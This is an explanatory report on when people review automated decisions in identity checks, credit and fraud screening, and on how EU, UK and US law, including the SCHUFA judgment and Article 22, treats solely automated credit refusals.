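# Human review of automated financial decisions: credit, payments and video identity checks

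## What do financial firms automate, and where can a person step in?

Banks, lenders and payment companies use software to check who a customer is, to decide whether to lend and to stop payments that look like fraud. An automated decision is an outcome that software produces for a customer by evaluating data about them. It can be as small as a request for a clearer passport photograph or as large as a refused mortgage. Some of these decisions go to a reviewer, a person who examines cases that the software has scored, flagged or decided. A decision is solely automated if no person took a meaningful part in it before it took effect. EU and UK law require special safeguards for such decisions when they seriously affect the customer.

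Simple software can fall within the UK's rules on automated decision-making (ADM), even without complex algorithms or artificial intelligence, according to *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

### One customer, three decisions

Suppose a woman named Ruth opens an account with a bank she has never visited. She types her name, date of birth and address into the bank's app, photographs her passport and records a few seconds of video of her face. The bank needs these for its KYC ("know your customer") checks, which establish who a customer is. KYC is part of customer due diligence, a financial firm's wider legal duty to identify its customers, understand its relationship with them and monitor that relationship for money laundering.

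One program then reads the passport's printed details and looks for signs of alteration. A face-matching program converts the face in the video and the passport photograph into two lists of numbers and calculates a similarity score from how close they are. A liveness check estimates whether a real person is in front of the camera, since a fraudster might hold up a photograph or replay a recording. Another program compares Ruth's name and date of birth with lists of people under financial sanctions and returns any possible matches. If no check finds a problem, the account can open within minutes. A blurred photograph typically leads to a request for a new one. A possible sanctions match typically goes to a reviewer, because many people share a name. Sending a case from the software to a reviewer is called a referral.

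Six months later Ruth applies for a loan. The lender first applies fixed rules, such as a minimum age. A credit model then uses her application form, her record at a credit reference agency (a company that collects people's borrowing and repayment histories) and perhaps her account activity to estimate the chance that she will fall seriously behind on repayments. This estimate is often expressed as a number of points. A separate calculation subtracts her spending and existing debts from her income to work out what she can afford.

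The lender turns the score into a decision by choosing cut-offs, for instance approving applicants above one score, refusing those below another and referring the ones in between. The ICO separates the two steps with the example of a car insurer whose system infers from social media posts whether a driver is "safe" or "unsafe". Producing the risk score is profiling, the ICO's term for analysing or predicting a person's characteristics or behaviour. The automated decision comes when the insurer bases the premium on that score and no person takes a meaningful part. So an analyst who tested the credit model last year, however carefully, has taken no part in the decision about Ruth's loan.

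Then Ruth sends £2,000 to a builder she has never paid before. The software calculates a fraud score from the amount, the time, the phone she is using, her earlier payments and whatever the bank knows about the receiving account. A rule may also flag the payment, for example because it is a large first payment to a new payee. The bank sends the money at once if the score is low, but if it is higher, the bank may show Ruth a warning or hold or block the payment. A transaction or customer flagged by monitoring software is called an alert, and a reviewer handling alerts may phone Ruth to ask what the payment is for. Slower programs search weeks of transactions for patterns of money laundering, and a firm may report what they find to the authorities.

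A reviewer can take a day to check a passport or a loan application, but Ruth expects her payment to arrive in seconds. Holding it for review affects her whatever the reviewer decides.

### Thresholds and the two ways of being wrong

A false acceptance lets through a case that should have been stopped, as when a phone unlocks for its owner's sister. A false rejection stops a case that should have gone through, as when the phone stays locked because its owner is wearing a scarf. In account opening, a false acceptance gives an impostor an account, and a false rejection turns away a genuine customer. In lending, a false acceptance approves a borrower who defaults, and a false rejection refuses an applicant who would have repaid.

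A threshold is the score at which the outcome changes, and moving it reduces one type of error but increases the other. Similarly, making a smoke alarm less sensitive can stop it going off over burnt toast, but also delays its warning of a real fire. The example below uses invented numbers to show the usual pattern. It has 1,000 account applications, 980 from genuine customers and 20 from impostors, each with a face-matching score from 0 to 100.

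| Lowest score accepted | Genuine customers rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 6 |
| 75 | 49 | 2 |
| 90 | 147 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 75 to 90 stops one more impostor and turns away 98 more genuine customers. As long as some impostors score higher than some genuine customers, no threshold can eliminate both errors. The ICO says that profiling in general is predictive, so it always has a margin of error. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error does, and the two errors often harm different people. The bank may have to absorb the loss from a fraud, while a rejected customer goes without an account.

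The table also shows that, at a threshold of 75, a reviewer would find 49 genuine customers among the 67 people the software rejects. Impostors are so rare that nearly three in four rejections are mistakes, even though the software accepts 95% of genuine customers.

Firms detect false acceptances more easily than false rejections. A lender learns about its false acceptances when borrowers stop paying, but it learns almost nothing about its false rejections because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay.

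Adding a human reviewer introduces another kind of error, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a bank reviewer may look at two rather different faces, see "94% match" beside them and click approve. The file then records a human check, but the outcome is the same as it would have been without the reviewer.

### Four points at which a person can act

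Suppose the credit reference agency has confused Ruth's record with that of another person of the same name who missed several payments, and her score drops. What happens next depends on where in the process the bank has people reviewing decisions.

The bank can treat the software's output as a recommendation and have a reviewer decide each case before the result takes effect. A loan officer then reads Ruth's file before she hears anything. The officer may notice that the missed payments belong to an address where she never lived, and approve the loan. A reviewer's decision that differs from the software's output, like this one, is called an override. Reviewing every case can in principle catch any single wrong approval or denial before it does harm, but it is slow, expensive and hardly possible for payments that must clear in seconds.

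Even here the officer needs more information than the score. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 81% of responding firms that used AI also used some method of explaining their models' outputs. One common method, Shapley values, estimates how much each piece of input data contributed to a prediction. For Ruth, it could show that the missed payments lowered her score, but not that they were somebody else's. The officer would have to learn that from the address or from Ruth. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 46% said they had only a "partial understanding" of the technologies, largely because outside suppliers had built the models.

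A cheaper arrangement lets the software decide the clear cases and refers only the rest to reviewers. The Bank of England calls such systems semi-autonomous and describes them as "designed to involve human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions". Under this arrangement, an officer reads Ruth's application if her score falls between the cut-offs, but if the false record has lowered her score below both, the software refuses her without anyone reading the file.

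The weakness of referral is that a reviewer can correct only the cases the software flags as uncertain. A good forgery that gets a high score never reaches a reviewer. The bank could refer every refusal, which would help Ruth but wouldn't catch the forgery. Referring more cases also adds to the workload, so the choice depends on costs and error rates. Firms also need somewhere to send referred cases. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found in October 2026 that some firms had deployed AI tools before settling who was responsible for them, and that these firms had no clear route for escalating issues or challenging decisions when risks emerged.

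Ruth can also complain, and a person then reconsiders the decision after it has taken effect. She can give the reviewer evidence the software never had, such as proof of where she has lived. But by then the car she wanted the loan for may have been sold. Complaints also reveal some kinds of error more than others, because wrongly refused customers complain and impostors who have opened accounts don't. Victims of fraudulent payments complain too, but the money may already be out of reach. Some people with a valid case never make it. The ICO warns that people in precarious finances and people with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge a decision.

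Finally, a firm can audit samples of finished cases, including those no reviewer saw. An auditor who checks 500 refusals against the original records might find Ruth's mixed-up file and a dozen like it, trace them to a carelessly written rule for matching names, and get the rule changed. Audits let a person correct the system itself, which matters because, as the ICO notes, an error such as out-of-date data can quickly affect many people. The audit does little for Ruth unless the bank reopens her case. Like the lender, even a careful auditor cannot look up whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

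Some firms want to put more weight on this last kind of oversight. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three meetings with banks and insurers about obstacles to adopting AI. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants said that AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, put the idea of a "human in the loop" under strain. Several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring what whole systems produce. That is reasonable, but practice lags behind. The Bank and the FCA surveyed firms again in 2026. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes stronger controls before a system goes live than afterwards. Firms widely reported human approval as a control, but this meant approving the system for use, not individual decisions such as Ruth's loan. Only around half of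 the firms reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a technology news report on the same survey.

### How common is automation?

The usual UK figures on AI in finance come from the Bank of England's 2024 survey of 118 firms, but the ICO misreports two of them in its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (March 2026). The Bank reported that 55% of all AI uses had "some degree of" automated decision-making, that 24% of those were semi-autonomous, and that 2% of all AI uses were fully autonomous. The ICO repeats the 55% but gives the 2% as a share of automated uses only. It makes the same mistake with the Bank's finding that 62% of all AI uses, whether or not they decide anything, are of "low materiality", meaning low impact or importance.

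A larger problem is that the ICO and the Bank define automated decision-making differently. The ICO uses the term for decisions without meaningful human involvement, but the Bank's 55% explicitly includes systems with human oversight built in (about 13% of all AI uses, taking 24% of 55%). So the 55% cannot be the share of AI uses that produce solely automated decisions, and the survey does not give that share.

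The survey counts uses of AI rather than decisions, so a credit model that scores every applicant at a large bank counts the same as a program that sorts the bank's internal mail. The 2% of uses that were fully autonomous could therefore make a small or a large share of the decisions that affect customers. The survey also found that a third of responding firms used AI to detect fraud, and another 31% expected to start within three years.

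The numbers look much smaller outside finance. The ICO cites a 2024 government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making, rising to 10% among large firms. The ICO suspects that many organisations label their systems "decision support" because a person is involved somewhere. That label does not establish whether the person's involvement is meaningful.

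The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the newest edition of the financial survey, came out on 26 October 2026. DIGIT reports that 86% of 196 responding firms used AI, up from 75% two years earlier. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed, so some of the rise may come from who answered. Among the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had agents that supported human decisions, 46% had agents that acted within set rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one sensitive task, such as approving customer outcomes or initiating payments.

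That 9% covers only agents. An ordinary credit model with a cut-off can also approve or refuse an applicant without human review, so the figure doesn't show that people still approve the other loans.

The ICO cites another government study, which covers organisations across the UK economy that have adopted AI. In it, 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and they don't measure how often a reviewer finds a mistake or changes a result.

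## When must a person take part in a credit decision in the EU and the UK?

Suppose Ruth applies for her loan on a lender's website. The software refuses her because her score from a credit reference agency is below the cut-off, and nobody reads her application. EU law bans refusals like this one, with exceptions, whereas UK law has permitted most of them since February 2026, subject to safeguards. Neither requires a person to approve every refusal before it goes out, but in most cases Ruth can ask for a person to review hers afterwards.

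### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and either have legal effects for that person or affect them "similarly significantly". The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Ruth's refusal qualifies. An instant approval probably qualifies too, since it leads to a binding contract.

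The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle. Although the article is worded as a "right not to be subject to" them, a lender without a valid exception breaks the law even if no customer objects. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret the article.

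The prohibition has three exceptions. Most online lenders would rely on the one for decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer. On a strict reading of "necessary", this exception would not cover the decision on Ruth's application, because the lender could have had an officer read it in the morning and automation was merely convenient. On a more generous reading, the exception would apply if the lender could not offer this particular product, a small loan decided on the spot, without automation.

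EU or national law can also authorise an automated decision if the same law protects the customer's rights and interests. The preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as possible uses of this exception.

Finally, the customer can explicitly consent to an automated decision. Consent is valid under the GDPR only if it is freely given, which is doubtful if the customer would otherwise have to go without a loan. A lender has a stronger case that consent was free if it also offers a slower decision by a loan officer.

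A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same protections. Such a law must also require the firm to use sound statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and guard against discrimination. An automated decision may use sensitive information, such as health, religion or trade union membership, only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

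A lender that uses the contract or consent exception therefore needs staff who can reopen a case, but they don't have to be on duty when the software makes the decision. The lender can also stay outside Article 22 by giving a person a real part in the decision before it takes effect. That person must weigh the case and be able to change the result, so just signing off on the software's output isn't enough.

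### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German credit reference agency that sells scores to lenders. It scores a person by placing them in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong.

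SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the individual inputs and their weights as trade secrets, and said it only supplied information while its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision.

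On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but according to its preamble a decision "may include a measure", and the Court took this to be broad enough to cover a calculation of someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A score that plays such a decisive role significantly affects the applicant, even if someone else sends the refusal.

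The Court also considered what would happen if the score were only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation of an automated decision, because it wouldn't have made one. The bank might owe her an explanation but generally couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. This argument is more persuasive than the one from wording, which reads "decision" very broadly, since a bank that receives a probability still has to choose what to do with it.

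The duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the credit reference agency "rather than just on the lender", as Boardman puts it in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The agency then needs an exception, but it usually has no contract with the applicant to rely on. However, Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller" (an organisation that decides how and why to use personal data), so the agency could argue that the applicant's loan contract with the bank is enough.

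Although national law seemed to be SCHUFA's better option, the relevant paragraph of Germany's data protection act regulates the use of scores, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it could also authorise their creation. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* notes that the Court of Justice sent this question back to Wiesbaden. Under the limits the Court set, a member state cannot authorise profiling that disregards the GDPR's general principles or fix in advance how a company's interests weigh against an individual's.

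The judgment doesn't list steps for a lender that draws strongly on such a score, but two courses follow from it. The first is to accept that the scoring is an automated decision. The lender would then be wise to check that the agency has a valid exception, and to settle which of the two companies will provide a person to hear the customer. The lender also needs its own exception if its software turns the score into a refusal without human involvement.

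Alternatively, the lender can give the score less weight, but its results must show this. If it still refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the score still plays the determining role and the agency is still making the decision, even if an officer signs every refusal. The Court set no threshold percentage. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that low scores led almost automatically to refusal, so a lender that often approves people with low scores could argue that the judgment doesn't apply to it.

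### A right triggered by any automation

Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, gives borrowers a separate right to have a person take part in a credit decision. The directive applies from 20 November 2026. It covers ordinary consumer loans but not mortgages, and now extends to loans under €200 and "buy now, pay later" loans.

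Article 18(8) gives consumers the right to obtain human intervention from the lender on request. This means they can get a clear explanation of the creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give the lender their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

The right arises where the assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This test is much wider than the one in Article 22, which covers only decisions based solely on such processing. Suppose an officer considers Ruth's whole file, in which a computed credit score is one item among several, and refuses her. Article 22 doesn't apply to the officer's decision, but Article 18(8) does, because the assessment involved software. On a plain reading, even a program that subtracts her spending from her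 income would be enough, and few lenders now assess applicants without at least that kind of software.

An applicant who asks for €10,000 and is offered €3,000 could also use Article 18(8), because its wording does not require a refusal. If the lender does refuse, it must tell the applicant without delay. Where applicable, the notice must also say that the assessment used automated processing, that the applicant has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

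The person who then reviews the case can't approve credit out of generosity, because the directive allows a lender to grant it only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. But the reviewer can correct the assessment. The directive requires relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other circumstances, which the lender must verify appropriately. The lender may not use social networks as a source or sensitive data such as health records, and may not base an assessment exclusively on credit history. If Ruth's low score came from the missed payments of another person with the same name, a reviewer has good grounds to recalculate it.

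The directive doesn't forbid the four-second refusal, but it gives Ruth a way to challenge it once her country has written that right into its own law. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to do so. A directive binds the states, and a borrower generally can't enforce one directly against a private lender, so if Ruth's country passes its law late, she will generally have to wait for the right.

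*EU and UK Drive Consumer Loan Reforms To Boost Protection* (Barling and Legler, October 2025) described Germany's bill while it was still a draft. The government had scheduled the law to take effect on 20 November 2026, the day the directive's rules begin to apply. The draft is narrower than the directive's text. It gives a right to a human decision when automated processing results in a refusal, but not when software merely supports the credit check.

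The draft sensibly requires a lender to tell the applicant about the right after the refusal, so that the information doesn't get lost among the papers that precede a contract. But the narrower trigger is hard to reconcile with the word "involves". Barling and Legler describe the directive as one of full harmonisation, meaning that states have little scope to add requirements. That principle should also count against removing requirements the directive imposes.

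### Oversight of the system under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, unless the systems are used to detect financial fraud. A credit-scoring system is still high-risk if an officer makes the final decision.

Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires lenders that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that work.

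Neither article requires anyone to look at Ruth's application before the lender sends the refusal. A lender could plausibly comply by having a small team that watches refusal rates, investigates odd patterns and can reverse individual results. It could therefore satisfy the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR, because good oversight of a system doesn't bring a particular decision within one of Article 22's exceptions.

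The AI Act also covers less software than Article 22. It applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, so it excludes a set of rules written entirely by people. It is less clear whether it covers simple statistical scorecards. Under the GDPR, it makes no difference whether the program that refused Ruth counts as artificial intelligence.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but for credit scoring they now start on 2 December 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that the EU split the AI proposals from the rest because the August deadline was close. Lawmakers adopted the AI part on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review reported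 that the change took effect on 27 July.

The 2024 text exempted most high-risk systems already in use when the duties began, unless their designs later changed significantly. If that exemption moves with the new date, a lender that installs a credit model in mid-2027 and does not significantly change its design may have no duties under Articles 14 and 26 for years.

### The proposed change to Article 22

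The rest of the Digital Omnibus, which the EU has not yet adopted, would amend the GDPR. The Commission's version included a rewrite of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) contains a recital, or explanatory paragraph, that sets out the purpose of the rewrite. The recital describes solely automated decisions as "allowed when specific conditions are met". It also addresses the dispute over the word "necessary" in the contract exception. A lender would not have to show that only software could have made the decision.

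The rewrite's stated aim is legal certainty. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, opposed it, objecting that it moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). The change of phrasing alone might alter little, because a decision that met none of the conditions would still be unlawful. But the clarification of "necessary" would matter a great deal to online lenders, because it would remove the strongest argument against the four-second refusal, which is that an officer could have read the file the next day.

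Under the recital, a company with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the least intrusive one. This comparison covers only automated solutions, so a lender would never have to compare its software with a human officer.

Member states seem to have resisted restructuring Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) found that changes to the article's "architecture" appeared to have been dropped from an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU law. A later draft restated the individual's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Neither report makes clear what happened to the narrower point about contracts, which could remain even if the article otherwise keeps its old structure.

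The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the position's main changes to the GDPR and mentions none to Article 22. This is consistent with the governments having dropped the rewrite, but it is weak evidence, because a news report on a 179-page text may leave out some changes.

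The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and negotiations can't begin until it does. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament and no date for a vote. For now, Article 22 still applies as the Court interpreted it in 2023.

### The UK's rules since February 2026

The UK has already gone further than the Commission proposed. It kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A UK lender no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent before its software can refuse Ruth. It needs a lawful basis for using her data, as for any other purpose, and must provide safeguards.

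Article 22A defines these decisions as ones that have a legal or similarly significant effect and are taken with "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as having a similarly significant effect.

The guidance also says that software isn't making a decision when it only applies a choice a person has already made, such as when a system turns away payment cards that a business decided in advance not to accept. A lender's refusal of everyone under 18 may be treated the same way. A model that weighs Ruth's repayment history clearly does make a decision, because it evaluates her.

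An automated decision is still automated even if the customer has a right to challenge it. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, with a person looking at the case only if the customer objects. The ICO considers that this decision lacks meaningful human involvement. Occasional spot checks aren't enough either, because a reviewer has to take part in every case.

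Article 22B keeps two restrictions. First, a lender may base a solely automated decision on sensitive data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law calls for the decision and a substantial public interest condition also applies. This could apply to lenders that feed bank transactions into their models, since a customer's payments may include union dues or donations to a church. Second, firms may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests" for these decisions. These are purposes that the law approves in advance, so firms don't have to weigh them against the individual's interests. Lenders can still rely on ordinary legitimate interests, which do require that weighing.

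Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the lender must give Ruth information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, and add to the safeguards, so these rules could change without a new Act of Parliament.

Ruth would notice little difference between being refused in London and in Dublin. In both places, software can turn her down and she can then ask for a person to review the decision. But if she or a regulator challenges the use of automation, an Irish lender has to show that an exception covered the refusal, while a British lender has to show only that it had an ordinary lawful basis, respected the two restrictions and provided the safeguards.

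UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it doesn't bind them, because it came after the UK had left the EU. The ICO's draft guidance is unclear about whether a credit agency's scoring falls under Article 22A. It defines a decision as a conclusion that may "impact or influence actions taken", which a credit score does. But its example of a car insurer treats the risk score as profiling and the premium as the decision.

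### If the lender had waited until morning

Suppose that the lender holds Ruth's application overnight and an officer decides it the next day. The officer might read the whole file and refuse her on all the evidence, or might spend ten seconds on each file and refuse everyone whose agency score is below the cut-off. The table compares these two cases with the original refusal.

| How the lender refused Ruth | GDPR Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | UK Articles 22A to 22D |
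|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, in four seconds | Unlawful unless an exception applies; under the contract or consent exception, human intervention on request | Explanation, her own view and a review, on request | Generally lawful; information and human intervention on request |
| Officer weighed the whole file | Does not apply | Same rights | Does not apply |
| Officer followed the agency's score | Applies to the agency's scoring, and probably to the refusal | Same rights | Applies to the refusal, because the officer's part was not meaningful |

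The AI Act has no column because its oversight duties would be the same in every row once they begin.

Awkwardly, in the middle row, a lender that takes more care before a decision has fewer duties to Ruth afterwards. Suppose the careful officer missed that the unpaid debts belonged to an address where Ruth had never lived. In the UK she could complain to the lender or ask the agency to correct its records, but Article 22C would give her no right to have the decision reviewed again, because a person had already taken a meaningful part. Article 22 of the GDPR wouldn't give her that right either. Article 18(8) does give it to EU borrowers, because software was still involved in the assessment. Germany's draft would not give it to them in this case, because it applies only after an automated refusal.

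## What do the United States and other countries require for credit decisions?

If Ruth lived in the United States, federal law would entitle her to know why the lender refused her, but not to have a person review her application again. American lending law focuses on what the lender must tell the customer, while Article 22 of the GDPR focuses on who or what made the decision. California and Colorado also have rules that give some refused applicants access to a human reviewer. Both sets of rules apply from 1 January 2027, although a court order limits Colorado's power to enforce its own.

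### Reasons without a reviewer

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the US federal law against discrimination in lending. According to the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

The regulation requires the lender to give Ruth the principal reasons for its decision, which means naming what in her circumstances counted against her, such as missed payments or a low income. The lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

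The lender also cannot just give Ruth the factors that lowered her credit score. The CFPB treats that as a separate duty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). That duty applies to anyone who acts against a consumer based on a credit report, not only to lenders. The factors explain her score, but the lender may have refused her because of her rent.

The duty to give reasons can arise before anyone fills in a form. If a man phones about a mortgage and the lender says it would turn him down because of a past bankruptcy, the CFPB's view is that the lender has denied an application and must give him a notice. This applies whether a program or a loan officer reached that conclusion.

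A specific reason helps Ruth, whose file contains another woman's missed payments. If the letter mentions missed payments, she knows at once that something is wrong, because she has never missed one. But a lender can meet these duties to send a notice by having software pick the reasons and print the letter, and they don't require an officer to read her reply.

### What bank supervisors expect of credit models

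Federal supervisors also look at the models themselves. Their current advice is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued on 17 April. It replaced 2011 guidance that had shaped how American banks test and approve their models.

The guidance calls for people to question a model throughout its life, a practice known as "effective challenge". These people need expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Banks would generally validate a model before first using it, then compare its outputs with what actually happened. For a credit model, that means checking whether the borrowers it rated as safe repaid. None of these steps requires a person to review an individual application such as Ruth's.

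The guidance mentions overlays, which are adjustments to a model's output, but never overrides. A bank might use an overlay after a flood, for example, to lower every score in the affected towns until it has newer data. An override changes the result for one applicant because an officer knows something about her. A bank could therefore follow the guidance closely without counting how often its officers disagree with the model or checking whether they were right. The Federal Reserve does say that where a model's design relies substantially on expert judgment, comparing outputs with outcomes helps to evaluate that judgment. But this applies to the judgment built into the model, not to an officer's later decision on Ruth's file.

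Under the guidance, a bank that buys a model should understand its design, the data behind it and how well it performs, even if the supplier withholds code, data or methods as proprietary. An American bank would fall short of this if it relied on an outside score as heavily as SCHUFA's clients did and knew as little about it.

However, falling short of the guidance would have limited consequences. It says that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so Ruth's affordability calculation probably doesn't count as one.

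Generative AI and AI agents are also outside its scope. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use these technologies. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

### California: an opt-out or an appeal

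Regulations under California's Consumer Privacy Act cover decisions to provide or deny a financial or lending service. Like Article 22, they apply only where software decides without human involvement. California judges human involvement by a three-part test of the reviewer's understanding, analysis and authority. If an officer who passes that test decides Ruth's application, the rules don't apply.

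They also don't reach every lender. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a company is exempt if it meets none of the privacy act's three thresholds: about $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A small online lender could therefore be exempt.

Colorado's act also covers some data that California's rules exempt, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026). A lender in California therefore needs to check whether an exemption covers the information in its loan applications before it sets up an appeals desk. The obvious first check is whether that information already falls under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law that protects financial privacy.

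Where the rules do apply, the lender must tell Ruth about the software before or when it collects the data the software will use. The notice must describe the kind of output the software produces, the part a person plays and how the lender would decide her application if she opted out. She can later ask how the software processed her information, what output it produced and how the lender used that output.

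The lender can then either let customers opt out of the automated decision and offer another process, or offer an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the result. The appeal is likely to be cheaper because it involves only customers who object to the outcome. An opt-out requires the lender to run a second process for anyone who prefers it, including people the software would have approved. If most lenders choose the appeal, Californians will have roughly what British borrowers have now, a software decision that a person reviews on request.

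The January date applies to systems already in use, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). A separate duty to assess the risks of such systems has already taken effect.

### Colorado: review where it is "commercially reasonable"

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original law took effect, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

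The act covers lending but leaves out fraud prevention, identity verification and money-laundering controls. It therefore applies to only one of the bank's three decisions about Ruth, the loan. It has no exemption for small firms.

Its trigger is much wider than California's. The software only has to "materially influence" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A credit score that an officer weighs alongside other evidence could qualify, much as it does under Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the act has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a person reviews. ZwillGen suggests that a company might still argue that the software had no material influence if a reviewer examined every output and the data behind it, then reached an independent view.

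That argument is hard to prove when the officer and the software agree, because the file shows a low score and a refusal, just as it would if the officer had copied the score. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that witnesses at a public hearing in October disagreed about such cases. Some wanted the state to ask whether the decision-maker had relied on the software, while others supported the state's draft approach, which presumes influence for certain kinds of output. As under the SCHUFA judgment, a lender's best evidence would be a record of approving people with low scores.

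If the software contributed to Ruth being refused credit, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also tell her how to find out more, including the program's name and the sources of her data. The lender can put this in the letter that federal law requires, if the letter also meets Colorado's requirements.

Ruth can then ask to have inaccurate data corrected, including the other woman's missed payments, but the act doesn't require the lender to correct opinions, predictions or scores, so she can't use this right to correct the score those payments produced. To get the refusal reconsidered, she needs the act's other right, an opportunity to have the decision reviewed by a trained person who has the power to change it. The lender must provide that opportunity only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

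Lenders' lawyers dislike even this qualified right. Before the governor signed the bill, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog, called human review of consumer lending decisions commercially unworkable and counterproductive for fair lending. The fair-lending worry is presumably that two officers might treat identical applications differently, which a model would not, and that their discretion could favour some groups. This worry has some force where an officer can weigh an applicant's character or prospects. It has very little in Ruth's case, because the officer only has to notice that the debts belong to someone else.

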